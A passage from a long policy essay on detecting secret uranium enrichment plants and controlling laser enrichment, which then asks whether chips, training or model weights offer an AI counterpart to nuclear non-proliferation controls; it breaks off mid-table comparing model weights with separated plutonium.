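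After the 1991 war the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights. In late June, acting on intelligence, they tried to stop a convoy carrying large electromagnets, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Electromagnetic separation uses a lot of electricity, which is a strong physical sign, but outsiders did not recognise it. This was partly because the United States had stopped using the method to make weapons uranium in the 1940s, and few experts expected anyone to revive it.

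**Natanz.** An Iranian exile group announced in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz, and American intelligence may have known of it earlier. Inspectors first saw the site in February 2003. At the time, Iran had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building the plant in secret was not in itself a violation.

Iran's more serious breach was testing centrifuges with uranium, without declaring it, at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran admitted this after inspectors took swipe samples there in August 2003 and found particles of enriched uranium. The exiles' announcement had alerted inspectors to the programme, and the samples established part of what Iran had done. Some of the particles turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts, so even a clear laboratory result needed further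 investigation.

Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that it was inside a mountain near Qom and that their intelligence services had been following it for years. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of earlier construction.

The images had not shown what the tunnels were for, but the planned size, about 3,000 centrifuges, was itself suspicious. The Wisconsin Project calculates that each of Iran's first-generation machines provides 0.79 SWU a year, so the plant would provide about 2,400 SWU a year, less than 3% of what a large reactor needs. But starting from reactor-grade uranium, the same machines could make nearly two significant quantities of weapons-grade material a year.

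The United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret enrichment programme, mainly because of its purchases. Nobody outside the country could confirm a working plant until November 2010, when North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and his colleagues a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building at Yongbyon that outsiders had long known as part of a fuel factory. IAEA inspectors had been at the site until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Satellite images showed the building's new roof but could not reveal the centrifuges inside.

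Analysts publicly identified another suspected plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, in 2018. Some specialists doubted that it enriched uranium and thought it might make centrifuge parts. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, and analysts matched the hall to the Kangson building.

These cases make detection look more successful than it is, because the table cannot include plants that nobody has found. They also do not test the air-sampling methods, which no one was using on the necessary scale. They do show that outsiders can learn of a programme well before they can locate its plants, as in North Korea. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) warned that small secret plants were far easier to build and operate than experts had said 25 years earlier.

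### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP). Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning and the visit never took place. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it "does not know IFEP's exact location". The agency also did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

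No method of detecting plants from a distance is likely to help much. A centrifuge plant in a tunnel would give off little heat and almost no uranium. Searching for a secret conversion plant would not help either, because Iran already had several tonnes of uranium hexafluoride when inspectors lost track of its stock. Satellite images of vehicles at the tunnel entrance cannot show whether they are there to move uranium, repair damage or equip a plant.

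There may be no working plant to find. Iran had said only that it was setting one up, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), and the bombing may have damaged it or interrupted the work. If Iran let inspectors in, they could probably settle this quickly by comparing the site with design drawings, counting any centrifuges and taking swipe samples. Before June 2025 they inspected sites in Iran almost every day. In the three months before the November 2026 report, the only nuclear plant they could visit was the Bushehr power station, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, proposed a gradual return and said his staff could resume work at short notice, but Iran ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions.

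## Do centrifuges and lasers make enrichment harder to control?

For about twenty years after the Second World War, enriching uranium took factories that few countries could afford. Centrifuges removed that barrier, and lasers may lower it further. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a laser enrichment plant that Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) plans to build at Paducah, Kentucky, which could become the first commercial plant of its kind. Suppliers adopted a policy in the 1970s of refusing to sell enrichment technology. Each easier method weakens that policy, because it works only while buyers cannot make the technology themselves.

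### Diffusion, centrifuges and lasers compared

Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by passing uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A molecule has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, so each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. A diffusion plant therefore needs hundreds of stages to make even reactor fuel.

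*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), contrasts centrifuges with early diffusion enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to make material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

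Most publicly available figures for laser enrichment come from one researcher, Ryan Snyder. His 2021 talk, *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, described a hypothetical plant making 32.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, a little more than one significant quantity.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges | Molecular lasers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,400 kWh | 50 kWh | Under 10 kWh | Snyder for centrifuges and lasers |
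| Constant power for one significant quantity a year | 1,500 kW | 31 kW | About 6 kW or less | Calculated from the row above, at 5,360 SWU |
| Floor space for about one bomb a year | No comparable estimate | A school cafeteria | 300 m² | Kemp for centrifuges, Snyder for lasers |
| Separation factor per stage | 1.0043 at most | Higher than diffusion | 2 to 20 | Calculated for diffusion; developer's claim for lasers, cited by Snyder |

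The figures in the first two columns come from decades of operation, while those in the laser column come from a model and a company's claim. Even if the laser figures are right, most of the change came with centrifuges. For a plant making one significant quantity a year, centrifuges need nearly 1,500 kW less than diffusion, and lasers would save only about 25 kW more.

Comparisons of floor space can mislead when the plants differ in output. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* contrasts a laser plant smaller than a basketball court with commercial centrifuge plants that often cover tens of thousands of square metres. But the laser plant makes material for about one bomb a year, while the commercial plants fuel many reactors. The laser plant's advantage over Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant is small or uncertain. Snyder claimed only that lasers need less space than "most"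 centrifuge designs, and put a question mark beside Urenco's.

### Can most states build a centrifuge?

Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, argues that denying technology can no longer do much to stop proliferation. The basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, while the engineering skills of ordinary states have steadily improved. He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), found that 14 had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. He also concluded that access to the technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, which would mean that the suppliers' rules were becoming less effective just as suppliers agreed on them.

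Kemp found that present-day controls would not have stopped the earlier programmes either, MIT News reported. He concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing why states want nuclear weapons and less into keeping equipment from them. The small number of nuclear-armed states supports his conclusion. If many countries could build an enrichment plant and only nine have the bomb, most of the others must be holding back by choice.

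Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed the article. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he noted that American specialists had disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and he doubted that one article would settle the question.

The record of restraint since 1978 supports two replies. The first is that Libya failed even with the Khan network's designs and parts, so not every government can build the basic machine. A defender of Kemp could answer that Libya tried to buy a programme without first training the engineers to run it. The second reply, which is harder to answer, is that export controls can work by delaying a programme until the government loses power, loses a war or changes its mind. Iraq lost a war and Libya changed its mind before either had succeeded.

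Kemp's cases also leave out governments that never tried because they expected to fail. His argument is strongest for determined states with a reasonable industrial base, such as Iran or North Korea, where controls at most delayed enrichment. Suppliers still have reason not to sell enrichment plants to such states, because a commercial plant provides better machines, trained staff and a legitimate reason to have them.

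### How lasers separate isotopes

Diffusion and centrifuges both use the small difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Laser methods use a slight difference in the wavelengths of light the two isotopes absorb. A laser tuned to uranium-235 adds energy to the atoms or molecules that contain it and leaves most of the others alone. The plant then has to separate the energized ones from the rest before they lose that energy.

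Atomic-vapour methods heat uranium metal until it vaporises. Laser light then strips electrons from the uranium-235 atoms, giving them an electric charge that the plant uses to collect them.

Molecular methods keep the uranium as hexafluoride gas. Australia's Silex Systems developed the best-known one, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). CSIS's *SILEX*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that infrared light changes how molecules carrying uranium-235 behave in a stream of gas, so that equipment downstream can draw off a slightly richer portion. CSIS calls the gain from each pass "modest", which is hard to reconcile with the company's claimed factor of 2 to 20, and the details that would settle the matter are secret.

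SILEX uses the same uranium hexafluoride as a centrifuge plant, so inspectors who track a country's hexafluoride could still notice a hidden SILEX plant. Atomic-vapour laser plants use uranium metal instead, and inspectors watching only hexafluoride could miss one. CSIS therefore overstates the case when it says that any enrichment method depends on hexafluoride.

### Abandoned and undeclared programmes

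Several governments spent heavily on laser enrichment and then gave up. The United States stopped developing its atomic-vapour process in 1999, and France ended a similar programme in the early 2000s. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, says that long efforts to make laser enrichment commercially viable, first with atoms and later with molecules, had limited success. These failures are some evidence that the method is difficult, although a process too expensive to compete with commercial centrifuges could still suit a government that wanted only a few bombs.

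In undeclared experiments in 2000, South Korean scientists used the atomic-vapour method to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, reaching 77% in one experiment. One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium weighs nearly 140,000 times as much. The experiments show that a well-equipped national laboratory can come close to weapons grade with lasers and keep the work from inspectors for four years, but not that it could have produced a useful amount.

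Iran also worked on laser enrichment in secret and said in 2003 that it had dismantled the equipment. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security later cited satellite images and other open evidence that the programme might still be active. It also reports that Iraq once had a secret laser programme. None of these countries is known to have made a significant quantity with lasers.

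### Would a laser plant be harder to find?

Most warnings about hidden laser plants trace back to Snyder's 2016 article. He modelled a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year, then estimated the floor space, energy and skill it would need. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016), summarising the article, said that such a plant might need less of all three than a comparable centrifuge plant.

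The model depends on several assumptions. Snyder did not have access to SILEX's design and wrote only that it "may be" an example of the process he described. He assumed an ideal plant and calculated the minimum performance its lasers would need, but did not show that anyone has such lasers. In his 2021 talk he called the paper "fairly limited" and suggested that the hardest part might be extracting the enriched gas and handling it between stages, a difficulty that an idealised plan can easily understate. The National Interest also mentions that some features of laser processes may make them unsuitable for large-scale HEU production.

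The industry's reassurances are no better supported. A GLE official said in August 2010 that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures but did not specify them. The company also claims low energy use, but CSIS notes that independent verification "remains limited". No commercial laser plant has operated yet, so any claim about how easy one would be to detect is an inference.

The inferred differences in size and power would add little to the problem of detection, because centrifuge plants are already very hard to spot from outside. NTI and CSIS also warn that fewer stages could shorten breakout time. By the calculation used earlier, breakout time depends on a plant's total capacity in SWU, however many stages it has. But fewer stages could shorten the delay before enriched material starts to come out, which matters when the calculated breakout time is only days.

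The warning about purchases is more persuasive. Suspicious orders can expose a secret centrifuge programme, but lasers and precision optics have many uses in industry, medicine and research, so an order for them is weaker evidence of enrichment. Snyder adds that research relevant to laser enrichment now takes place in many countries, some of it for medical isotopes. But general skill with lasers is not enough to enrich uranium. NTI expects high-powered systems to remain difficult for many states to obtain, and a plant would also need people who can handle uranium hexafluoride safely.

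### The dispute over a proliferation review

Australia and the United States agreed in 1999 on terms for transferring SILEX to America. In June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy classified the technology. CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the Paducah project, says the entire public record of that decision is five sentences long. Classification makes the process harder to copy, but it prevents outside scientists from checking how much risk the process poses.

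Francis Slakey and Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* in 2010 that the benefits of laser enrichment did not justify the danger. They estimated that it would save an American household no more than about $2 a month, according to UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. Their comparison looks less complete today because the United States has since banned Russian enriched uranium, and a new domestic source has value beyond household savings. But a more valuable plant would also make the technology more attractive to others. Snyder worries less about Paducah itself than about commercial success that draws other countries into the research and spreads skilled people and equipment through channels that are hard to monitor.

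In November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society to require a proliferation assessment from every company seeking to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The society argued that the existing procedure left the relevant facts scattered across an application. It pointed out that GLE had already commissioned such an assessment without revealing secrets or delaying its project.

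While the petition was pending, GLE was seeking a licence to build a laser enrichment plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. The NRC issued the licence on 25 September 2012, less than a month after a correspondent asked it to assess proliferation first. GLE never built the plant, which CSIS attributes to low uranium prices.

The commission rejected the petition the following year. NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives three main reasons:

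- A company has no access to the intelligence needed for a meaningful assessment.
- The State Department and other agencies are responsible for non-proliferation policy, and a licensing case is the wrong place to make it.
- The NRC's own rules already protect nuclear material and secret technology at the plants it licenses.

The first reason is sound, but it supports having the government write the assessment. The NRC's second reason was that the executive branch had already considered SILEX's risks in an assessment supporting the 1999 agreement with Australia. By law, such an assessment focuses on whether the partner's safeguards and controls are adequate. The 1999 agreement's assessment also came before any commercial demonstration of SILEX and could not have judged how a working plant would affect other countries. As for the third reason, guards and classification rules can prevent theft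 from a plant, but they cannot stop foreign scientists from concluding that the method works and developing their own version.

The commissioners still instructed staff to check periodically whether the rules could meet new proliferation challenges from technologies the NRC had not licensed before (memorandum by Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

### The Paducah licence

The new licence allows GLE to produce up to 6 million SWU a year and up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). That would meet almost half of current American demand for enrichment, which NTI puts at about 13 million SWU. GLE would start with about 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the old diffusion plant next door. The lasers would first restore this material to the natural level of uranium-235, then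 enrich natural-grade uranium to no more than 8%.

The 8% limit is a condition of the licence, and nobody outside the project can tell how highly the equipment could enrich uranium. Enriching uranium to 8% takes about 84% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. This matters little at Paducah, since the United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and has no need to divert reactor fuel, but it would matter if a country without them built a similar plant and promised to respect the same limit.

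WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* reported that GLE hopes to begin production by 2030. The company has begun clearing the site, plans to start construction next year and estimates the cost at $1.76 billion. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, owns 49% of GLE and has agreed to buy all of its enriched output. Silex Systems owns the other 51%. The owners have not yet made a final investment decision. GLE says it completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025, but it is still scaling up the technology. Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a plant will be built, since the Wilmington licence went unused.

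The NRC finished its review in 16 months, two months ahead of schedule. Its staff examined safety, security, IAEA and domestic safeguards, and the protection of secrets. The law also required them to consider the "common defense and security". Their environmental review did not cover the spread of the technology. NRC's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026), a draft published in March, lists "Nonproliferation" and the implementation of IAEA safeguards among the issues outside its scope.

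The staff's review also received less independent scrutiny than the commission had first planned. NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), a notice published in March, announced a mandatory hearing at which a licensing board would check whether that review was adequate. In August the NRC cancelled that hearing and reopened a separate proceeding for objections from outside parties.

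Paducah therefore received a security review, but there is no public record of the broader assessment the physicists had requested. The executive branch may have made one in secret. The only government assessment of SILEX's proliferation risks that the NRC cited in 2013 was already 14 years old, and CSIS still sees a need for a comprehensive public one.

SILEX is also new enough to fall under the exception that Canada won in the suppliers' 2011 guidelines, so partners may share the technology without black-box terms while they develop it. If the Paducah plant succeeds, suppliers will have to decide whether the black-box rule should cover laser plants, just when other countries have the strongest reason to want one.

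## Does making an AI model include any comparably narrow step?

No stage in making an AI model is as narrow as enrichment or reprocessing. The closest is large-scale computation, which requires scarce chips and large buildings, but the same computation gives a model both its useful and its dangerous abilities. Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell centrifuges and still sell reactor fuel. Nobody has found an equally clean way to supply AI's useful abilities while withholding the dangerous ones.

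### Six tests from the nuclear case

The history of the fuel cycle suggests six tests for a step that suppliers might withhold:

- The dangerous use needs it. A state cannot make a bomb without either an enrichment plant or a chemical separation plant.
- Ordinary users can do without it. Nineteen countries run power reactors with neither step, and no power reactor needs uranium enriched to 90%.
- It is hard to copy. Diffusion plants met this test far better than centrifuges do.
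- Outsiders can see it. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, while a centrifuge plant releases almost nothing.
- Inspectors can count its product. They can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, though the error at a large reprocessing plant can exceed a significant quantity.
- Few can supply it. Four producers dominate the enrichment market.

Neither enrichment nor reprocessing passes every test, so it would be unfair to require an AI step to. Some tests matter more than others, though. A step is easier to control if it is hard to hide or copy, but controlling it achieves little if the dangerous use can go ahead without it. If ordinary users also need the step, controlling it takes away the benefits along with the danger.

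### How a frontier model is made

Making a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, begins with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip supply chain with very few firms at several stages. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The American company Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the main type of data-centre chip.

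Developers also collect data, much of it from the internet, and pay people to label examples or demonstrate tasks. The longest computation, called pre-training, then turns the data into a model. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Across many models, the average prediction error has fallen roughly as a power of the computation used:

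error ∝ C⁻ᵏ

C is the number of operations and k is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore reduces the error by about the same fraction.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then deploys the model by running copies for users or publishing the weights for others to run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy may need only a few dozen chips, although a popular service needs thousands.

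The next table applies the six tests to these stages, with the two nuclear steps for comparison. The ratings are judgements.

| Step | Dangerous use needs it | Ordinary users can do without it | Hard to copy | Visible | Countable product | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Yes, for a uranium bomb | Yes | Less than before | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | Yes, for a plutonium bomb | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
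| Chip manufacture | Mostly | The factories, but not the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data collection | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Pre-training | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Deployment | Yes | No | No | Only on a large scale | No | No, once weights are public |

Chip manufacture has the best ratings. The ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and anyone can count finished chips. The rows for chip manufacture and pre-training contain "mostly" because specialised models could be dangerous with far less computation, which Sastry and colleagues list among the limits of controlling computation.

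Data collection is a poor point of control because anyone can copy a published data set. Most users might manage without some specialised data, such as detailed work on pathogens.

Pre-training fails the test of being a step ordinary users can do without, because they rely on its results even though few of them will ever run it. A reactor owner who buys fuel receives uranium that cannot explode, whereas someone who buys access to an AI model receives the abilities that pre-training produced, except any that safeguards block. Reinforcement learning fails for the same reason, since it also makes models more useful. It is also harder to single out than pre-training, because it runs on the same kinds of chips and, in the 2024 account, takes less computation.

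### The case for computing power

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling AI through computing power, or "compute". They rate each ingredient of a model on whether outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude others from using it, regulators can measure it and few firms supply it. Compute scores high on all four criteria, while data, algorithms and skilled staff score high on none. Two governments can run the same algorithm at once, but they cannot use the same chip for different work at the same moment.

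Electricity use supports the claim about detection. The paper cites an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 800 times the power of a centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year, and about 17 times that of a diffusion plant with the same output. A large training cluster is therefore more like the conspicuous enrichment plants of the 1950s than the ones inspectors now struggle to find. But satellite images would not show what the chips were computing, and most large data centres also do other work.

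The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. According to the paper, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one.

The paper's appendix compares making an AI model with processing uranium. Fabrication turns raw materials into chips, as mining and milling turn ore into yellowcake. Training turns computation into a more or less capable model, as enrichment turns uranium into reactor fuel or weapons material. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is inexact, because training uses chips to process data. It suggests that a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

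If computing is the comparable step, selling chips abroad is like selling centrifuges. Nuclear suppliers have mostly avoided such sales or tried to limit them to sealed units. Renting out computing time is more like selling enrichment, since the provider keeps the machines and can cut off a customer. But a cloud customer can leave with the weights of whatever model it has trained, while an enrichment customer gets back uranium enriched to an agreed level.

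In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material. States would track chip inventories, monitor shipments and build location-reporting features into the chips. This non-proliferation policy is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, while the great powers are expected to be restrained by threats of sabotage. Stopping a terrorist group is more achievable than stopping a large industrial country, because the group cannot build a chip industry. But such a group would probably use or steal someone else's frontier model rather than train its own, so Hendrycks and colleagues also call for protecting model weights and adding safeguards against misuse.

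They also call uranium the "linchpin of atomic power" and say states that secured it could limit the spread of weapons. The nuclear record gives little support for this claim. A bomb needs only a few tonnes of natural uranium, a tiny fraction of what power reactors use each year. After the Second World War, American officials expected a shortage of high-grade ore to delay the Soviet bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Suppliers later had more success by withholding the plants that process uranium and used fuel, so chips are better compared with centrifuges than with uranium.

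### The case that the step keeps shrinking

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a policy for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, since many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. The cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a government, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering it. As the cost falls, more data centres can train such models, and monitoring them all becomes impractical.

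The point about a government's budget is the weakest, because money does not immediately buy chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with billions to spend were waiting months or years for large orders. The point about falling costs is much stronger, as a comparison with enrichment shows. Centrifuges made each SWU cheaper but did not change how many SWUs a bomb requires.

In AI, both the price of an operation and the number of operations needed for a given ability are falling. The amount of computation a given sum buys has doubled about every two to two and a half years, so an identical training run costs about a quarter as much after four or five years. Better algorithms reduce the cost further by shortening the run. A fixed limit on computation would therefore permit more capable models each year. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and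 more ordinary research.

Sastry and colleagues expect controls to delay others in gaining an ability, and they want governments to use that time to prepare defences. But the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, so developers with the most chips could stay ahead at the frontier even as older abilities became cheap.

Computation after pre-training complicates control further. Sastry and colleagues note that many runs of a smaller language model, followed by a choice among the answers, can match fewer runs of a larger one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

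P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easier for a computer program that can be tested than for an open scientific question. Attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than this calculation suggests.

These gains still require chips, and 50 attempts take about 50 times the computation of one. Computing power therefore remains a possible control, but the training run becomes a poorer place to apply it. A regulator who measured only pre-training would miss what reinforcement learning adds and what users add by running the model for longer, while covering all of it would mean supervising the chips that ordinary customers use every day. Someone who starts from published weights can also skip pre-training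 altogether, which has no close parallel in the nuclear case. Bomb designs alone have seldom been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues more generally that AI's abilities and risks are coming to depend less on very large amounts of computation.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for nuclear weapons, that AI has no such bottleneck, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They would put more effort into resilience, such as better cyber defence for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They warn that a policy that relies on one bottleneck could fail suddenly if a breakthrough made training much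 cheaper.

The nuclear case supports that warning, since centrifuges were a breakthrough of that kind. But the essay overstates how stable nuclear control was when it says the system did not need rebuilding every few years. Governments added major rules in 1978, 1992, 1997 and 2011, several after discovering that the old ones had failed.

Controls on chips have a mixed record. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and some governments use the amount of computation used in training as a threshold for regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese firms will eventually reproduce the technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing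 advanced AI.

A 2026 commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and says the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years as controls tightened. It says that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, Chinese models with published weights rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

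Traffic on one platform shows what its customers choose, often on price, so it is weak evidence of which models are most capable. It also doesn't show how far China would have come with unlimited chips. Still, a policy that delays a rival by months achieves much less than one that delayed some enrichment programmes by years. Most of this evidence concerns China, whose industry few other countries can match, so it is a poor guide to whether chip controls would stop a smaller state.

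### Useful and dangerous abilities come from the same training

Controlling computing power would not separate AI's benefits from its dangers, even if computing power were as scarce as advocates of controls hope. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, chips resemble enrichment and reprocessing in that few countries have them on a large scale, but AI lacks the sharp division between civilian and military use that nuclear programmes have.

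That division is less sharp than the article suggests, since the same centrifuges can serve both purposes. It is sharper in the uranium than in the equipment. The buyer of reactor fuel gets all the electricity the fuel can provide, but cannot turn the uranium into bomb material without an enrichment plant. The two uses therefore differ in a physical property of the uranium, its enrichment level, which the supplier can check before delivery.

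Large-scale training produces nothing comparably narrow. A model learns to predict text on every subject in its data, and when it gets better at finding faults in programs, it helps both owners who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium.

A supporter of controls could reply that most people do not need the most capable model. Governments might then treat a certain level of training as the equivalent of 5% enrichment and restrict only what is above it. This is the best answer available, but it works only if the dangerous abilities begin above the level that ordinary users need. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business uses, most illicit uses and the core military uses. If so, the people the limit was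 meant to stop could also manage with the models it permits.

It would also be hard to know where to set such a limit. The amount of computation used in training predicts a model's average error well, but it does not reliably predict when the model will be able to do a particular task. Some researchers have found that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, while others attribute much of this to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. An inspector can be sure that uranium enriched to 4.5% cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but can judge only roughly what a model can do from the number of operations used to train it.

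Some proposals avoid the problem by copying nuclear institutions instead of the fuel cycle. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) treats licence terms that limit how a recipient may pass on an AI system as the counterpart of controls on enrichment technology. A licence may deter a company that fears being sued, but a recipient who ignores it still has the system. In that respect, a licence is more like a buyer's promise of peaceful use than a refusal to sell centrifuges.

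The IAEA's bargain is hard to copy in AI for a related reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the bargain as states accepting safeguards in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. Nuclear suppliers could offer reactors and still withhold enrichment, but an AI supplier that offered full access to its best model would have much less left to withhold.

### What the Baruch Plan can show

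Governments tried to divide nuclear technology into safe and dangerous parts before many countries had it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union countered with a proposal to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore draw lessons from how people reasoned and negotiated, and put little weight on the outcome itself. This is sensible, and it rules out arguing that AI control must fail because the Baruch Plan did.

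The 1946 consultants, who included some of the world's best-informed nuclear scientists, put power reactors running on "denatured" fuel on their list of safe activities. Zaidi and Dafoe say that such fuel was not technically possible, which is fair for plutonium but too strong for uranium. If experts could misjudge a physical property they could measure, anyone who declares AI models safe to share should expect to revise some of those judgements.

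Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Inspecting data centres would raise the same difficulty. Sastry and colleagues think that monitoring what a foreign country's chips compute is probably too intrusive with current techniques, and that even a visit to count the chips might reveal other secrets.

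The differences between the early nuclear era and today mostly make AI harder to divide into controlled and uncontrolled steps. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, when its economic value was still unclear, whereas private companies lead AI and already sell it around the world. In 1946 few customers would have lost anything if governments had withheld enrichment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nuclear controls took decades to build and still have significant gaps, and that AI's rapid development leaves less time. It also discusses as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls ingredients as well as weapons. Many of those ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so the convention may be a closer match for chips than a treaty about uranium.

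Withholding chips would depend on the governments of the countries that supply them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which describes a similar dilemma in nuclear energy and AI, notes that states and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not the IAEA, apply nuclear export controls. An "IAEA for AI" could inspect data centres, but it could not by itself stop a chip sale. The leading firms in the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whereas fifteen countries agreed the nuclear export guidelines in 1977. Agreement among fewer governments should be easier to reach, although each would give up sales of a product with many more civilian customers than reprocessing plants ever had.

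## Are frontier model weights like separated plutonium?

Controls on chips apply while a model is being trained. Once training ends, the model's abilities lie in its weights, and anyone with a copy can run it without repeating the work. Separated plutonium is similar, because a bomb-maker who obtains 8 kg of it needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. This similarity justifies guarding unreleased weights heavily. The comparison fails once a copy leaks, because anyone who has it can duplicate the weights at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium.

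### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Separated plutonium | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | A reactor and a reprocessing plant | $78 million and nearly $200 million to train two leading models of 2023 |
| Size | 8 kg for one significant quantity | Terabytes, which fit on a few disks |
| Copying | Impossible: more plutonium takes more used fuel | Almost free |
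| Theft | Leaves the owner short | Leaves the owner's copy intact |
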